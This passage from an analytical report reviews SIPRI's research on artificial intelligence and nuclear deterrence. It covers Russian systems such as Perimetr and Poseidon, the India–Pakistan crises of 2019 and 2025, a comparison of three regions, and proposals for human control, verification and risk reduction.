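These figures would put Russia well ahead of the United States, which contradicts the authors' own judgement, because the tables mix very different things. Russia's five deployed entries include Perimetr, the cold war retaliation system, whereas the American table mostly lists experimental projects and leaves out many older automated systems already in service. The only American entry marked as deployed is the Aegis missile defence system, and the only description of its AI is that it uses an active radar seeker. The "AI in use" column can also mislead, because a tick may refer to a prototype that no unit had received.

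Some entries have little to do with nuclear forces. The British table includes Brimstone, a conventional missile, and Darktrace, a commercial cybersecurity product that the armed forces may not have used. It has no row for submarine-launched missiles, although these carry the United Kingdom's only nuclear weapons. The French table's description of cyber research repeats the wording used for an American competition, apparently by mistake.

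Sea Hunter, an American uncrewed ship, appears under "physical security", although it was designed to find and follow submarines. In volume I, Frank Sauer used it as an example of a conventional system that might threaten another state's ability to retaliate.

The tables are still useful as a list of projects to investigate. They include only one deployed system with a direct role in ordering a nuclear launch, and it dates from 1985. The survey found no public evidence that any of the four had put machine learning into launch decisions.

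### Agreement among the essayists

Boulanin reported that the 14 contributors to volume I reached broadly similar conclusions regardless of their country. All wanted international discussion of military AI, and most thought states should first learn the technology's limits.

Several contributors also thought that AI mostly makes old nuclear risks worse. When SIPRI announced the volume, it presented this as a finding of the whole book and concluded that "solutions already exist". The volume's own summary was more careful, adding that states should still explore new policies. The solutions it listed, such as no-first-use pledges and lower alert levels, are familiar, but none of the four Euro-Atlantic nuclear powers has a no-first-use pledge.

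The agreement carries some weight because Russians and Americans shared it, but it is weaker evidence than 14 independent judgements would be. SIPRI chose the contributors, most had discussed the subject at the same workshop, and they drew on a small literature, some of which they had written themselves.

They differed more over where the danger would come from. Rickli thought it would come from misperception, because deterrence is partly psychological. He therefore wanted nuclear powers to make clear communication about their AI a high priority. This would help if governments told the truth and rivals could check it, but claims like Kobylash's are easy to make and hard to verify.

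Sauer thought the more immediate problem was conventional war. He described an attack as a cycle of six steps: finding a target, fixing its position, tracking it, selecting it, engaging it and assessing the result. The side that completes the cycle first has an advantage, so when one side automates a step, the other has a reason to do the same. Human supervision then takes time that neither side wants to lose. Sauer feared that opposing autonomous weapons could react to one another and escalate a fight in a split second, before anyone could intervene.

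Sauer connected this to nuclear doctrine. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States warned that it might use nuclear weapons in response to a major non-nuclear attack, including one on its warning and command systems. Russia already held a similar position. If autonomous conventional weapons can reach such systems more easily, the two countries are more likely to have to decide whether to carry out these threats. Sauer described the American position as a move away from using nuclear weapons only to deter nuclear attack, although the United States had never formally adopted that restriction.

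He proposed no-first-use pledges and lower alert levels, which would give leaders more time to examine a warning. These remedies would work whether or not AI caused the danger. But a government that fears losing its weapons to a surprise attack is the least likely to take them off alert, and the project expected AI to increase that fear.

### Are insecure states more likely to automate?

Horowitz argued that a state's willingness to accept more automation depends mainly on how vulnerable it thinks its second-strike capability is. A government that expects an enemy to kill its leaders or destroy its weapons at the start of a war gains more from machines that react quickly or keep working when communications fail. It may automate early warning, put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles or plan to launch sooner. A government confident in its second-strike capability gains less and can give more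 weight to the risk of malfunctions.

Horowitz compared official statements. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who led the US Air Force's nuclear bomber and missile forces, said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21 bomber, particularly because it would carry nuclear weapons. In 2012 his Russian counterpart, Lieutenant General Anatoly Zhikharev, had said that Russia could have an uncrewed nuclear bomber by the 2040s. Horowitz considered Russia generally secure but afraid of American conventional superiority. The cold war fits the same pattern, since the Soviet Union connected its signal rockets to sensors and the United States did not.

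The United Kingdom and France are a harder test. Each has a far smaller arsenal than Russia, and all British nuclear weapons are on submarines, so on numbers alone they should be more tempted to automate. The survey found no sign of this. Both are allied to the United States, and perhaps both trust their submarines to survive. This would be consistent with Horowitz's argument, which is about how vulnerable states feel. But the argument is then difficult to test, because analysts cannot observe how insecure a government feels. If they judge it by how much the government automates, the theory will always seem right.

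Wealth, military culture and past investment could also explain some of the difference. A state that already relies on automated retaliation has the equipment and trained people to continue, whatever it now thinks of its rivals. Horowitz stressed that progress in AI was uncertain, and suggested that fear of hacking might make states much more hesitant than his argument implied.

### Russia and human control

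Topychkanov opened his essay on Russia by stating that automation had "never replaced the human in the loop" of its nuclear forces. His account of the Perimetr retaliation system makes this less reassuring. Once alerted, the system requests a yes or no from the General Staff, then from the leader's nuclear briefcase, then from any command centre of the missile forces. If nobody answers, that counts as permission and the system starts the retaliation. Authorized commanders can see each step and cancel it, so people remain in control in one sense. In David Hoffman's version, which the synthesis report used, officers in a bunker still had to act.

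The two publications also differ on whether Perimetr is working. Topychkanov cited Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, who confirmed in 2011 that it was operational again, and a retired general who said the same in 2018. The synthesis report, which Topychkanov co-wrote, treats Putin's hints of its return as unsubstantiated in one chapter and lists the system as deployed in the next. The generals' statements are better evidence than Putin's hints, but both generals had a reason to make Russian retaliation sound certain.

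Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater vehicle that can carry a nuclear warhead, raises a different question about control. Putin presented it in March 2018. The next month, Russia told governments discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that no autonomous system can work "without a human behind it". It argued that responsibility lies with whoever programs the machine or orders its use.

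The two positions are consistent if human control means that a person decides to launch. In the same paper Russia doubted that anyone could define how much control was enough and wanted each state to set its own standard. Boulanin and colleagues concluded that Russia did not consider direct, continuous supervision necessary. They added that other nuclear-armed states also have weapons that operate without such supervision once activated.

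A ballistic missile also flies without supervision after launch, but only for about half an hour. An underwater vehicle travelling 8,000 km at an assumed 100 km an hour would take more than three days. In that time a war could end, or leaders could discover that they had acted on a false alarm. Topychkanov reported that operators were supposed to supervise Poseidon throughout its mission using an antenna trailing behind it. He doubted that they could keep the connection without giving away its position, especially in combat. If he was right, Russia would have to choose between being able to recall the weapon and keeping it hidden.

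Topychkanov expected Russian doctrine to affect which kind of automation mattered. Perimetr suits a defensive posture, in which Russia absorbs an attack and retaliates with everything left. The Soviet Union had about 39,000 warheads in 1985, but by 2018 Russia had about 6,850, of which 1,420 were deployed. Topychkanov doubted that enough would survive an American first strike for mass retaliation. He expected American withdrawal from the 1987 treaty banning ground-launched missiles of intermediate and shorter range, which followed in August 2019, to make their survival less likely. He thought Russia might move towards limited, pre-emptive nuclear strikes, for which Perimetr would matter less and autonomous strike weapons more.

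The numbers did fall, but the conclusion does not clearly follow. If only a tenth of the 1,420 deployed warheads survived, Russia could still fire about 140, probably enough to deter. Poseidon is also an odd weapon for a pre-emptive strike because it would take so long to arrive. Horowitz noted that it might wait off an enemy's coast indefinitely and would be extremely difficult to detect. Those qualities suit retaliation better and support his view that Russia wanted it out of insecurity.

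### Statements and weapons since 2020

In a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the launch order to the intelligence and warnings that leaders receive. The promise does not exclude AI from that work, and the three governments did not specify how closely a person must check the software's output.

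Russia did not join that paper, and it has continued developing the weapons that worried the essayists. In October 2025 Putin announced successful tests of Poseidon and of Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that the survey had listed as under development. Outsiders cannot confirm how well either weapon performed or how autonomously each operates.

Conventional forces have adopted AI faster than nuclear forces. Boulanin and colleagues listed Project Maven as research in 2020, and American commanders reportedly used its successor, the Maven Smart System, in the war against Iran. France set up an agency for military AI in 2024. The United Kingdom's 2025 defence review promised a network linking sensors to weapons by 2027. These developments shorten the targeting cycle that worried Sauer, though none is a nuclear system.

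## Policy documents and expert essays: South Asia, and how the three regions compare

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and have fought each other several times since. In 2020 neither had put much AI into its armed forces, so SIPRI's survey mostly covered their intentions, and most of the essays in volume III were about what might happen later. Some of what they described has since happened. In May 2025 the two countries sent hundreds of drones at each other during four days of fighting, the first time two nuclear-armed states had done so.

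### What India and Pakistan planned

Topychkanov recalls that in 1988, before India openly had nuclear forces, one of its ministers told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that nuclear command systems "stand in danger of becoming increasingly automated". Thirty years later, two Indian government expert groups were working on AI in parallel. The commerce ministry's group published a report on social and economic problems, with a short subsection on national security. The defence ministry asked its group how India could become a significant power in military AI, including in nuclear warfare, and did not release the full findings.

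Boulanin and colleagues had to work from scattered statements. India opposed a ban on autonomous weapons but told other governments in 2019 that "complete autonomy cannot be given to weaponized platforms". General Bipin Rawat, the army chief, said India had to keep up with China's spending on AI.

India's defence research organization had run an AI laboratory since 1986, with more than 300 employees, but expertise was still scarce. One estimate put the number of AI professionals in India at 29,000, and another found that only 4 per cent had worked on methods such as neural networks, which would be fewer than 1,200 people. A few companies dominated military contracts, and many weapons depended on Israeli or Russian partners. The survey concluded that AI did not yet play a crucial role in India's nuclear weapon systems. As evidence that India was at an early stage of adopting military AI, it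 said the Rustom-2 surveillance drone first flew only in 2018. The drone had flown in November 2016, but this hardly changes the conclusion.

In their survey, Boulanin and colleagues judged Pakistan the least able of the nuclear-armed states to use recent AI in its nuclear forces. Its only official AI plan was an education and business initiative launched in December 2018 by President Arif Alvi, whose office carries no executive power. The country trained too few engineers, and the best often left. In 2018 its government put about $3.3 million into AI. Boulanin and colleagues compared this with $480 million in India, but the Indian figure covered other emerging technologies too, so the gap in AI spending is unknown. They expected Pakistan to get most of its military AI from abroad, probably from China, which supplied 55 per cent of its arms imports between 2008 and 2018.

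Pakistan's armed forces had published nothing on their plans for AI. The survey's guesses were that Pakistan would not fully automate its nuclear command and that its other choices would depend on what it thought India was doing. Some Pakistani experts already feared that AI would improve India's surveillance from space and help it find Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

Pakistan was also one of the first states to support a ban on autonomous weapons, partly on strategic grounds. In 2018 it told other governments that states facing defeat by such weapons would be reluctant to give up their weapons of mass destruction, and that other states would want to acquire them. The SIPRI project made much the same argument about insecure nuclear powers. Pakistan is one of those powers and was describing its own position, though it also had an interest in banning weapons that India was better placed to build.

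The survey's tables of AI in each state's "nuclear deterrence architecture" are as hard to compare here as they are for the Euro-Atlantic powers. These are counts of their entries:

| State | Entries | Deployed | In production | In research and development | Status not given | No example found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 15 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Pakistan | 9 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

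In the tables, Pakistan appears to be ahead of India, which contradicts the text. One reason is that the Pakistani table counts terrain matching as AI. A cruise missile with this system compares the ground beneath it with a stored contour map, as American missiles did in the 1980s. The Indian table marks the use of AI in India's cruise missiles as absent or unclear. The other deployed system in the Pakistani table is a command-and-control system that Pakistan's armed forces described in 2012 as fully automated, but Boulanin and colleagues could not tell what the automation did.

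### Two doctrines and a third rival

India has much larger conventional forces than Pakistan and has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, though since 2003 it has reserved the right to use them in response to a chemical or biological attack. Pakistan has made no such pledge and is prepared to use nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack. It has built short-range nuclear missiles to stop an Indian invasion. Kritika Roy of the Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses in New Delhi, writing in Topychkanov's volume, described the result as a stability–instability paradox, in which nuclear weapons had prevented all-out war between the two countries but left room for limited fighting.

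AI could therefore raise the nuclear risk even if it didn't help India find Pakistan's warheads. If it made India's army faster or its missiles more accurate, Pakistan might face conventional defeat sooner and have to decide earlier whether to use nuclear weapons. Pakistan might also try to deter India by threatening to use them sooner. A disarming Indian strike seems less likely. SIPRI estimated that Pakistan had 160 warheads in early 2020, so even an attack that destroyed 90 per cent of them would leave 16.

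India also has to plan for China, which has a stronger economy and larger armed forces. A surveillance system that India builds to watch Chinese missiles could also watch Pakistani ones, so Pakistan may respond to preparations not aimed at it. China sells weapons to Pakistan, and Roy wrote that India was increasingly concerned about their partnership. If India responds to both countries, China has another reason to strengthen its own forces. A later SIPRI report (2021) recommended talks in flexible groups of India, Pakistan, China, Russia and the United States, because the relationship between India and Pakistan explains too little on its own.

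Militant attacks set off the India–Pakistan crises of 2001, 2008, 2016, 2019 and 2025, and the group responsible may want a war that neither government wants. Maaike Verbruggen, a researcher at the Institute for European Studies in Brussels, pointed out in volume III that AI can generate convincing satellite images of missile launchers being built or moved. Networks of fake accounts could then exaggerate public anger and increase the demand for retaliation. After a real attack, forged images would reach people who already expected the worst. Roy also feared that some states might give autonomous weapons to insurgents or terrorists.

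### The eight essays

The eight contributors were two Indians, two Sri Lankans, two Russians, a Pakistani and Verbruggen, who is from the Netherlands. They disagreed most about how soon AI would matter. Roy thought Indian companies had enough expertise to meet basic military needs but expected cautious procurement to slow adoption. Roy also thought that using machine learning in India's most critical weapon systems would take many years and probably "another revolution in AI".

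Part of Roy's caution came from the events of 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another in ways their makers had not foreseen and American share prices briefly collapsed. She asked what would happen if autonomous weapons reacted to one another in the same way on a battlefield. The comparison is useful but limited, because exchanges can halt trading and cancel trades, while commanders cannot reverse a missile strike.

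Sanatan Kulshrestha, a retired Indian rear admiral, thought conventional weapons might soon cause as much damage as an early atomic bomb, without the radiation. He expected explosives made with nanoscale metal particles to be about twice as powerful as existing ones, and he expected swarms of small drones to deliver them.

The bomb dropped on Hiroshima released about as much energy as 15,000 tonnes of TNT. Matching that would take 1.5 million drones, each carrying 5 kg of an explosive twice as strong as TNT. But a large explosion wastes much of its energy near the centre, and the area exposed to a given blast pressure grows only with the two-thirds power of the energy. About 13,000 drones, spread out evenly, could therefore cover the same area. This estimate ignores fire, air defences and drones that fail, so Kulshrestha's prediction was premature, though less far-fetched than the figure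 of 1.5 million makes it seem. He worried that a state could use such weapons to devastate an enemy without breaking the taboo on first use of nuclear weapons. This is especially dangerous with Pakistan, because its doctrine means it might respond with nuclear weapons anyway.

Two of the four essays in the volume's technical part are about other regions. Verbruggen wrote mainly about the United States and its European allies. She argued that AI in ordinary military systems could matter more to nuclear stability than AI in nuclear weapons. For example, software that plans the movement of troops and supplies can help ready a force for war sooner, leaving civilians less time to object. She also doubted that AI would improve air defences enough to change strategic relations, whereas the synthesis report lists missile defence among four destabilizing uses of AI.

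Dmitry Stefanovich, of the Primakov Institute in Moscow, wrote about Russia. He described a neural network that researchers had proposed in 2018 to predict how much longer missile-force equipment would keep working. They had tested it at full scale, but not on military equipment. He also warned that people who nominally make decisions may base them entirely on data from machines.

Topychkanov asked whether South Asia needed a new theory of deterrence or could use the cold war one. He listed four things that had kept deterrence between the superpowers stable: acceptance of mutually assured destruction, agreed limits on weapons, second-strike forces with ample reserves, and crisis communications. India and Pakistan have crisis communications, including a line between their military operations chiefs. They have no agreed limits on their arsenals, and their second-strike forces are much smaller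 than the superpowers' were.

Saima Aman Sial, of the Center for International Strategic Studies in Islamabad, thought AI could make deterrence more stable by improving early warning, giving leaders a clearer view of crises and making the threat of retaliation more credible. But she was worried on the whole, and thought that doctrines of pre-emption, combined with AI in offensive and defensive weapons, could increase the nuclear risk. Boulanin and colleagues cited her essay, with those by Horowitz and Saalman, for the view that a state unsure of its nuclear forces may find the benefits of delivering nuclear weapons autonomously worth the danger.

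The volume's two essays on remedies were by Sri Lankans, whose country would suffer from a nuclear war between its neighbours but has no say over their weapons. Yanitra Kumaraguru, a law lecturer at the University of Colombo who coordinated the national branch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, wanted a treaty banning autonomous weapons because she thought using them would break humanitarian and human rights law. Malinda Meegoda, of the Lakshman Kadirgamar Institute in Colombo, preferred more modest steps, such as centres for reducing nuclear risk and an agreement on incidents at sea.

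### Misread drones in 2019 and after

The workshop participants did not yet think it credible that misread drones could lead to nuclear use in South Asia, mainly because neither India nor Pakistan used armed drones much. A crisis was already under way when they met in Colombo. On 14 February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama in Kashmir. Before dawn on 26 February, the second day of the workshop, Indian aircraft bombed a site near Balakot in Pakistan. Pakistan retaliated the next day, shot down an Indian fighter and captured its pilot, whom it released on 1 March.

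Crewed aircraft did nearly all the fighting, as the participants' reasoning would suggest. Releasing the pilot also gave both governments a way to end the crisis, which neither would have had if the aircraft had been a drone. But on 27 February Indian air defences made a mistake of the kind the project feared. They shot down one of their own helicopters, thinking it was an enemy aircraft, and killed the six people on board. This did not affect the nuclear risk, because the victims were Indian and Pakistan had nothing to respond to.

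The judgement would change if armed drones became common, if they or similar missiles could carry nuclear warheads, if warheads were ready to launch, or if India weakened its no-first-use pledge. Some of this was already happening by 2020. Boulanin and colleagues listed three types of Pakistani cruise missile that could carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. They also cited reports that India and Pakistan were moving away from storing warheads separately from missiles as they prepared to put nuclear weapons at sea. In August 2019 India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, said that the future of the no-first-use policy would depend on circumstances.

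On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos, a conventional cruise missile, into Pakistan, where it crashed without killing anyone. Pakistan did not retaliate, and India admitted the accident two days later. The two countries had agreed in 2005 to notify each other of ballistic missile tests, but the agreement does not cover cruise missiles. Pakistan's restraint is encouraging, although the two countries were at peace and only one missile had arrived. Pakistan would have found the same accident much harder to dismiss on the night of 26 February 2019, during the Balakot crisis.

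### The fighting of May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. Both sides then used drones heavily. India said that Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones to 36 places in one night. Pakistan said it had shot down dozens of Indian drones, including Israeli-made Harops, which circle over an area until they find a target. On 10 May India hit several Pakistani air bases with missiles, Pakistan struck back at Indian bases, and the two sides agreed to stop fighting.

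Armed drones had therefore become common, but there is no public evidence that either side mistook one for a nuclear weapon. If each drone independently had a one-in-10,000 chance of being misread in this way, a night with 400 drones would have about a 4 per cent chance of at least one such mistake. The real chances are not independent, because an officer who has already seen 50 small drones is less likely to think the next one is nuclear. For the same reason, a single unidentified object in a quiet week may be more dangerous than a swarm during a war.

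The clearest nuclear signal came after India's missile strikes. One of the bases hit, Nur Khan, is near the headquarters of the organization that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. On the same day, Pakistan's armed forces announced that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, the body that controls the weapons. The defence minister later said no meeting had taken place. Pakistan probably meant the announcement as a warning, and nobody has shown that any weapon's readiness changed. The episode resembles entanglement more than the misreading of a drone, because an attack on an ordinary military target came close enough to the nuclear command to raise questions about what India intended.

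Little can be learned about AI from the May 2025 conflict, because neither government has published enough to show which decisions software influenced. The use of drones does not show that AI was involved, since a person can steer a drone throughout its flight and an older one can follow a programmed route. Topychkanov's volume had argued that AI was unlikely to cause a nuclear war in the region for the foreseeable future, because both countries had so little of it in their forces. The conflict does not refute this, but the related argument about drones held for only about six years.

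Khan (2026), in *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, argues that the danger now comes from conventional forces. She accepts that AI does not run nuclear launch systems in either country. She expects it to speed up weapons, make attacks easier to deny, rush decisions and affect which side thinks it has the advantage. These effects would matter most in a short conflict like the one in 2025, when attacks on air bases came three days after the first strikes.

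Manpreet Sethi, a nuclear specialist at the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies in New Delhi, is more reassuring about a deliberate first strike. *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability* (Sethi 2026) describes four ways AI could upset deterrence: it could expose nuclear forces, make command networks less secure, shorten the time for decisions, and exaggerate what a rival can do. One of her main examples of the threat to command networks is code-breaking by quantum computers, which are a different technology from AI. She argues that deterrence is still partly insulated from these effects because no attacker could be certain of destroying every weapon its enemy might retaliate with.

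Sethi is right that this certainty is out of reach, especially with a Pakistani force of 160 or more warheads. But her argument applies best to a state considering a first strike to disarm its rival. If Pakistan used nuclear weapons first, it would more likely be to stop a conventional defeat, and India's ability to retaliate would not remove the fear of that defeat. Sethi's brief is about nuclear-armed states in general and does not examine the 2019 or 2025 crises.

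A paper presented at Harvard's Belfer Center addresses a real problem in these crises. It argues that better surveillance makes each side more suspicious, so that a rival's restraint looks like preparation for an attack, and that this danger is especially serious between India and Pakistan. On 7 May 2025 India said it had avoided Pakistani military sites and did not want to escalate, but Pakistan prepared to retaliate anyway. Pakistan may have disbelieved India, or it may have believed India and still refused to let an attack on its territory go unanswered, an explanation that doesn't involve AI.

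### How the three regions compare

The table summarizes the positions reported by the project as they stood in 2019 and 2020.

| | Euro-Atlantic | East Asia | South Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main worry | Fighting too fast for people to control, and officers who overlook the limits of their software | American sensors and weapons that threaten China's smaller nuclear force | A limited war that pushes Pakistan towards nuclear use, with China as a third rival |
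| State thought likeliest to take risks | Russia | North Korea | None named, though Pakistan best fits the project's reasoning |
| What holds danger back | Several warning systems and practised procedures | China's no-first-use pledge, and weapons not kept on constant alert | Little military AI, India's no-first-use pledge, and weapons not kept on constant alert |
| Measures favoured | Clear communication about AI, no-first-use pledges and lower alert levels | International rules on autonomous weapons (China's position) | A ban on autonomous weapons, or regional dialogue and confidence-building |

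Some of these differences would have appeared no matter who attended the workshops. Russia and the United States keep weapons ready to launch within minutes, and India and Pakistan do not. North Korea has few ways to compete with American conventional forces. Pakistan is willing to use nuclear weapons first, and India says it would not. These differences also correspond to factors the project had named in advance, such as arsenal size, the speed of adoption and how evenly matched the rivals are.

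The last row depends much more on who was invited to write. Sri Lankans wrote both essays on remedies in volume III, so the South Asian entry records what two people from a state without nuclear weapons wanted, not what India or Pakistan would accept. Only one essay represents Pakistan. No Chinese author wrote for the volume, although its Indian contributors see China as a rival. The East Asian entry is also less representative than it looks, because it records only the position that China took in international talks.

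The calm tone of writing about South Asia may have a similar explanation. Topychkanov noted that researchers in India and Pakistan generally avoid writing about how their countries might use nuclear weapons, because it can seem to expose weaknesses. An American who describes a failure in American early warning takes less risk. If fewer people in South Asia are willing to describe a disaster in public, a comparison of essays will make the region look safer than it is.

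The experts also belonged to a small international circle, which makes the regions look more alike. Topychkanov wrote about Russia in volume I, edited volume III and co-wrote the synthesis report. A 2025 conference volume from CISS, Sial's institute in Islamabad, contains talks by Topychkanov and Rickli, another contributor to volume I. In volume III, contributors of every nationality agreed that AI could make a state feel safer but also make it doubt that its nuclear forces would survive. The Euro-Atlantic and East Asian experts had said much the same.

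The project therefore only partly supported the hypothesis of regional difference. The regions differed in their weapons, doctrines and rivalries before AI arrived, and experts expected AI to worsen each region's existing weaknesses. The project did not establish the more interesting claim that the same AI system would have a different effect in each region. SIPRI could have tested this by giving one scenario, such as the drone lost near Murmansk, to equal numbers of experts from each region and recording their answers separately, but the synthesis report contains no such results.

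## The recommendations and what has become of them

Boulanin and colleagues recommended raising awareness of the risks, being more open about AI, cooperating on shared problems, and agreeing on limits to AI in nuclear forces. They wanted the cooperation to include AI tools for arms control because they thought AI could make nuclear forces safer as well as more dangerous.

### How AI could make deterrence more stable

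Boulanin and colleagues expected faster and more reliable warning to give leaders a better picture of a crisis, and AI to help armed forces guard and maintain nuclear weapons. Predictive maintenance uses software trained on how parts behave before they fail, so that engineers can replace them in time. This is probably the least controversial use of AI in nuclear forces. A wrong prediction usually leads only to an unnecessary repair, and a state loses nothing when its rival's warheads are less likely to have an accident.

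Some of this is already happening. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the United States uses AI to model its nuclear stockpile and monitor the condition of its weapons. It also mentions a civilian use of much the same technique at China's Hongyanhe nuclear power station, where inspection robots help to predict faults.

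Crisis simulations were another hoped-for benefit. A good one lets officials practise decisions they would otherwise face for the first time in a real emergency. But officials can learn the wrong lesson if the designers have misjudged how the opponent would behave.

SIPRI's researchers also thought AI could help states build weapons that were more likely to survive an attack, such as hypersonic vehicles and uncrewed submarines. This benefit is doubtful, because an uncrewed submarine may reassure the state that owns it but alarm others, and the researchers listed autonomous nuclear delivery among the four uses of AI most likely to upset deterrence.

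The SIPRI researchers thought AI would be more likely to strengthen strategic stability where two rivals already had similar forces, because both would accept their own vulnerability and feel better prepared for a crisis. Few nuclear rivals have similar forces. India and Pakistan do not, and neither do the United States and China.

### Machine learning as a tool for inspectors

Arms control agreements need verification that states do what they promised. The satellites and software that a government uses to watch for an attack can also help other countries detect secret weapons work. In an essay for volume I of SIPRI's *The Impact of AI on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, Anja Kaspersen and Chris King, who both worked for the United Nations, pointed out that satellite images were becoming easier to obtain while software was getting better at reading them. Private groups could therefore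 do work that only technologically advanced states could do before. Boulanin and colleagues gave two American examples. The Federation of American Scientists had formed a task force on using machine learning to analyse trade data and satellite images, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative was looking for signs of weapons programmes in public data.

Monitoring nuclear tests is a more developed use. An underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, and software has to work out which tremors recorded at different stations came from the same event. A research programme led by the University of California, Berkeley, did this with a machine learning method that estimates probabilities. The researchers wrote that the method could keep updating its estimates of background noise and wave travel times without controlled explosions for calibration. The organization preparing for the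 1996 nuclear test ban treaty was also working on machine learning for its network of monitoring stations.

Kaspersen and King also cited a University of Tokyo tool that predicted which way the wind would carry radioactive material up to 33 hours ahead, with an average accuracy of 85 per cent. They suggested recording export licences and buyers of sensitive goods on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, to make it harder for smugglers to divert the goods. A ledger makes records difficult to change, but it cannot show whether they were true when entered.

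In a separate box on verification, Boulanin and colleagues described two obstacles. Good training data is scarce because there have been few secret weapons programmes to learn from. Inspectors would have to decide which data to collect and whether public sources were reliable enough. A state that wanted to cheat could also plant misleading data.

The shortage makes it hard to test a system as well as train it. If a program misses no secret sites in *n* independent tests, the highest miss rate that still fits the result, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. A program that correctly identified all 30 secret sites on which inspectors tested it could therefore still miss about one site in ten. A government building a new secret site would also try to make it look different from the old ones.

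The other obstacle is that the software is opaque. Boulanin and colleagues wrote that there was no reliable mathematical method for verifying machine-learning systems, especially large neural networks. If a program flagged a building as a weapons plant, inspectors might be unable to explain why to the accused government.

Both problems matter less if inspectors use the software only to decide where to look. They can then examine the images themselves or ask to visit, so a false alarm wastes their time but does not become an accusation. Seismic monitoring is the most promising application, because scientists have recordings of many earthquakes and past nuclear tests. Searching for secret warheads is probably the least promising.

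### Matching measures to risks

Boulanin and colleagues divided the risks into three levels. Some come from AI itself, such as unpredictable software or software that an enemy can fool. Others come from its military use, such as faster fighting, weaker human control, misread intentions and the spread of AI weapons to armed groups. The third level is specific to nuclear weapons and includes pressure to strike first, accidental or inadvertent escalation, and an arms race.

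Work at each level needs different people. Governments cannot make software reliable by negotiating with one another, because much of the expertise is in universities and companies. But progress on reliability would help at the other two levels, since officers can control a system better if they know how it will behave. The table combines two diagrams and text from the synthesis report.

| Risk | Measures | Who would act |
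|---|---|---|
| Software that is unpredictable or easy to fool | Better testing, national certification, joint research | Scientists, companies and governments |
| Operators who trust a system too much or too little | Training, clearer displays, trials with users | Armed forces |
| Rivals who misread each other's military AI | Published strategies, a named official to contact, notice of exercises | Governments, alone or by agreement |
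| False alarms | Several kinds of sensor, checks by trained analysts, warning systems kept apart from launch systems | Armed forces of nuclear-armed states |
| Pressure to strike first or quickly | No-first-use pledges, lower alert levels | Leaders of nuclear-armed states |
| A machine that orders a launch | A promise of human control, or a treaty | Nuclear-armed states, with wider support |

Boulanin and colleagues preferred to judge measures by whether states would adopt them. A treaty carries the most weight, but it can take decades to negotiate and may end up requiring only what every government already accepts. A state can adopt unilateral measures quickly, but it can also drop them quickly. The researchers saw confidence-building measures as a useful compromise. These are voluntary steps, such as exchanging information, that make rivals less likely to misjudge one another.

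SIPRI's researchers assessed the available forums but did not assign each measure to one. The review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) had crowded agendas and drew mostly diplomats, who might lack technical knowledge. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva works by consensus and had not agreed on a programme of work since 2009. It set up a group on preventing nuclear war in 2018 but did not renew it in 2019. The researchers thought the best UN forum was the First Committee of the General Assembly, which deals with disarmament and can appoint expert groups and draft non-binding resolutions. They also wanted talks elsewhere, including between Russia and the United States and in regional bodies in Europe and Asia.

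### Safeguards a state can adopt alone

Most of the proposed technical and organizational safeguards draw on the Cold War false alarms and the Patriot accidents of 2003. Boulanin and colleagues wanted states to keep early-warning systems separate from the systems that launch weapons, with people as the only link between them, and to let only people interpret warnings and authorize launches. They recommended that operators learn a system's weaknesses and that engineers test how well people understand its displays. They also recommended that no launch decision rest on a single source of information, and that states use different sensors, and programs trained on different data, so that the results can be checked against one another.

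They also recommended keeping machine learning out of the most critical parts of nuclear forces, especially command and control, until engineers had reliable ways to test it. Shahar Avin and S. M. Amadae argued for a similar exclusion in volume I. Nuclear weapons must always work when leaders order their use and never work otherwise, and Avin and Amadae thought machine learning would introduce weaknesses that undermined both requirements. They suggested writing the exclusion into the rules for buying equipment. This is practical because a government can enforce its own contracts without trusting a rival.

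To show with 95 per cent confidence that a warning system gives a false alarm on no more than one day in 1,000, engineers would need to test it for about 3,000 days (more than eight years) without one. They could speed this up with simulated data, if they trusted the simulation. After any major software update, they would have to decide whether to start again.

In volume II, Vadim Kozyulin, a Russian arms control specialist, used the term "strategic time pressure" for what happens when AI shortens the time available to analyse a situation and armed forces hand it more of the work to keep up. He described three stages. At first, people tell the software what to do at every step. Later, they give it a plan and let it work out the details. Finally, they state only the objective. He imagined a commander who chose from a list of scenarios compiled by AI and pressed the start button. That commander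 would formally have authorized the attack, so it would not have broken the rule that only people may launch weapons.

Lower alert levels and no-first-use pledges would give people more time. Boulanin and colleagues favoured both, but noted that some workshop participants, notably Russians and Americans, disagreed about universal no-first-use pledges. They also admitted that neither step was likely, partly because American allies opposed a no-first-use pledge. Little has changed since, and Su and colleagues found in 2025 that states whose postures allow launch before an attack lands seemed to be holding on to them more firmly.

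### Raising awareness

Boulanin and colleagues recommended raising awareness because governments cannot reduce a risk they have misunderstood. They wanted the discussion to include companies, universities and civil society, and to extend beyond countries that already agreed with one another. They proposed starting with informal talks between outside experts, then bringing in officials, and leaving negotiation to governments. Informal talks can cover general questions without touching on secrets.

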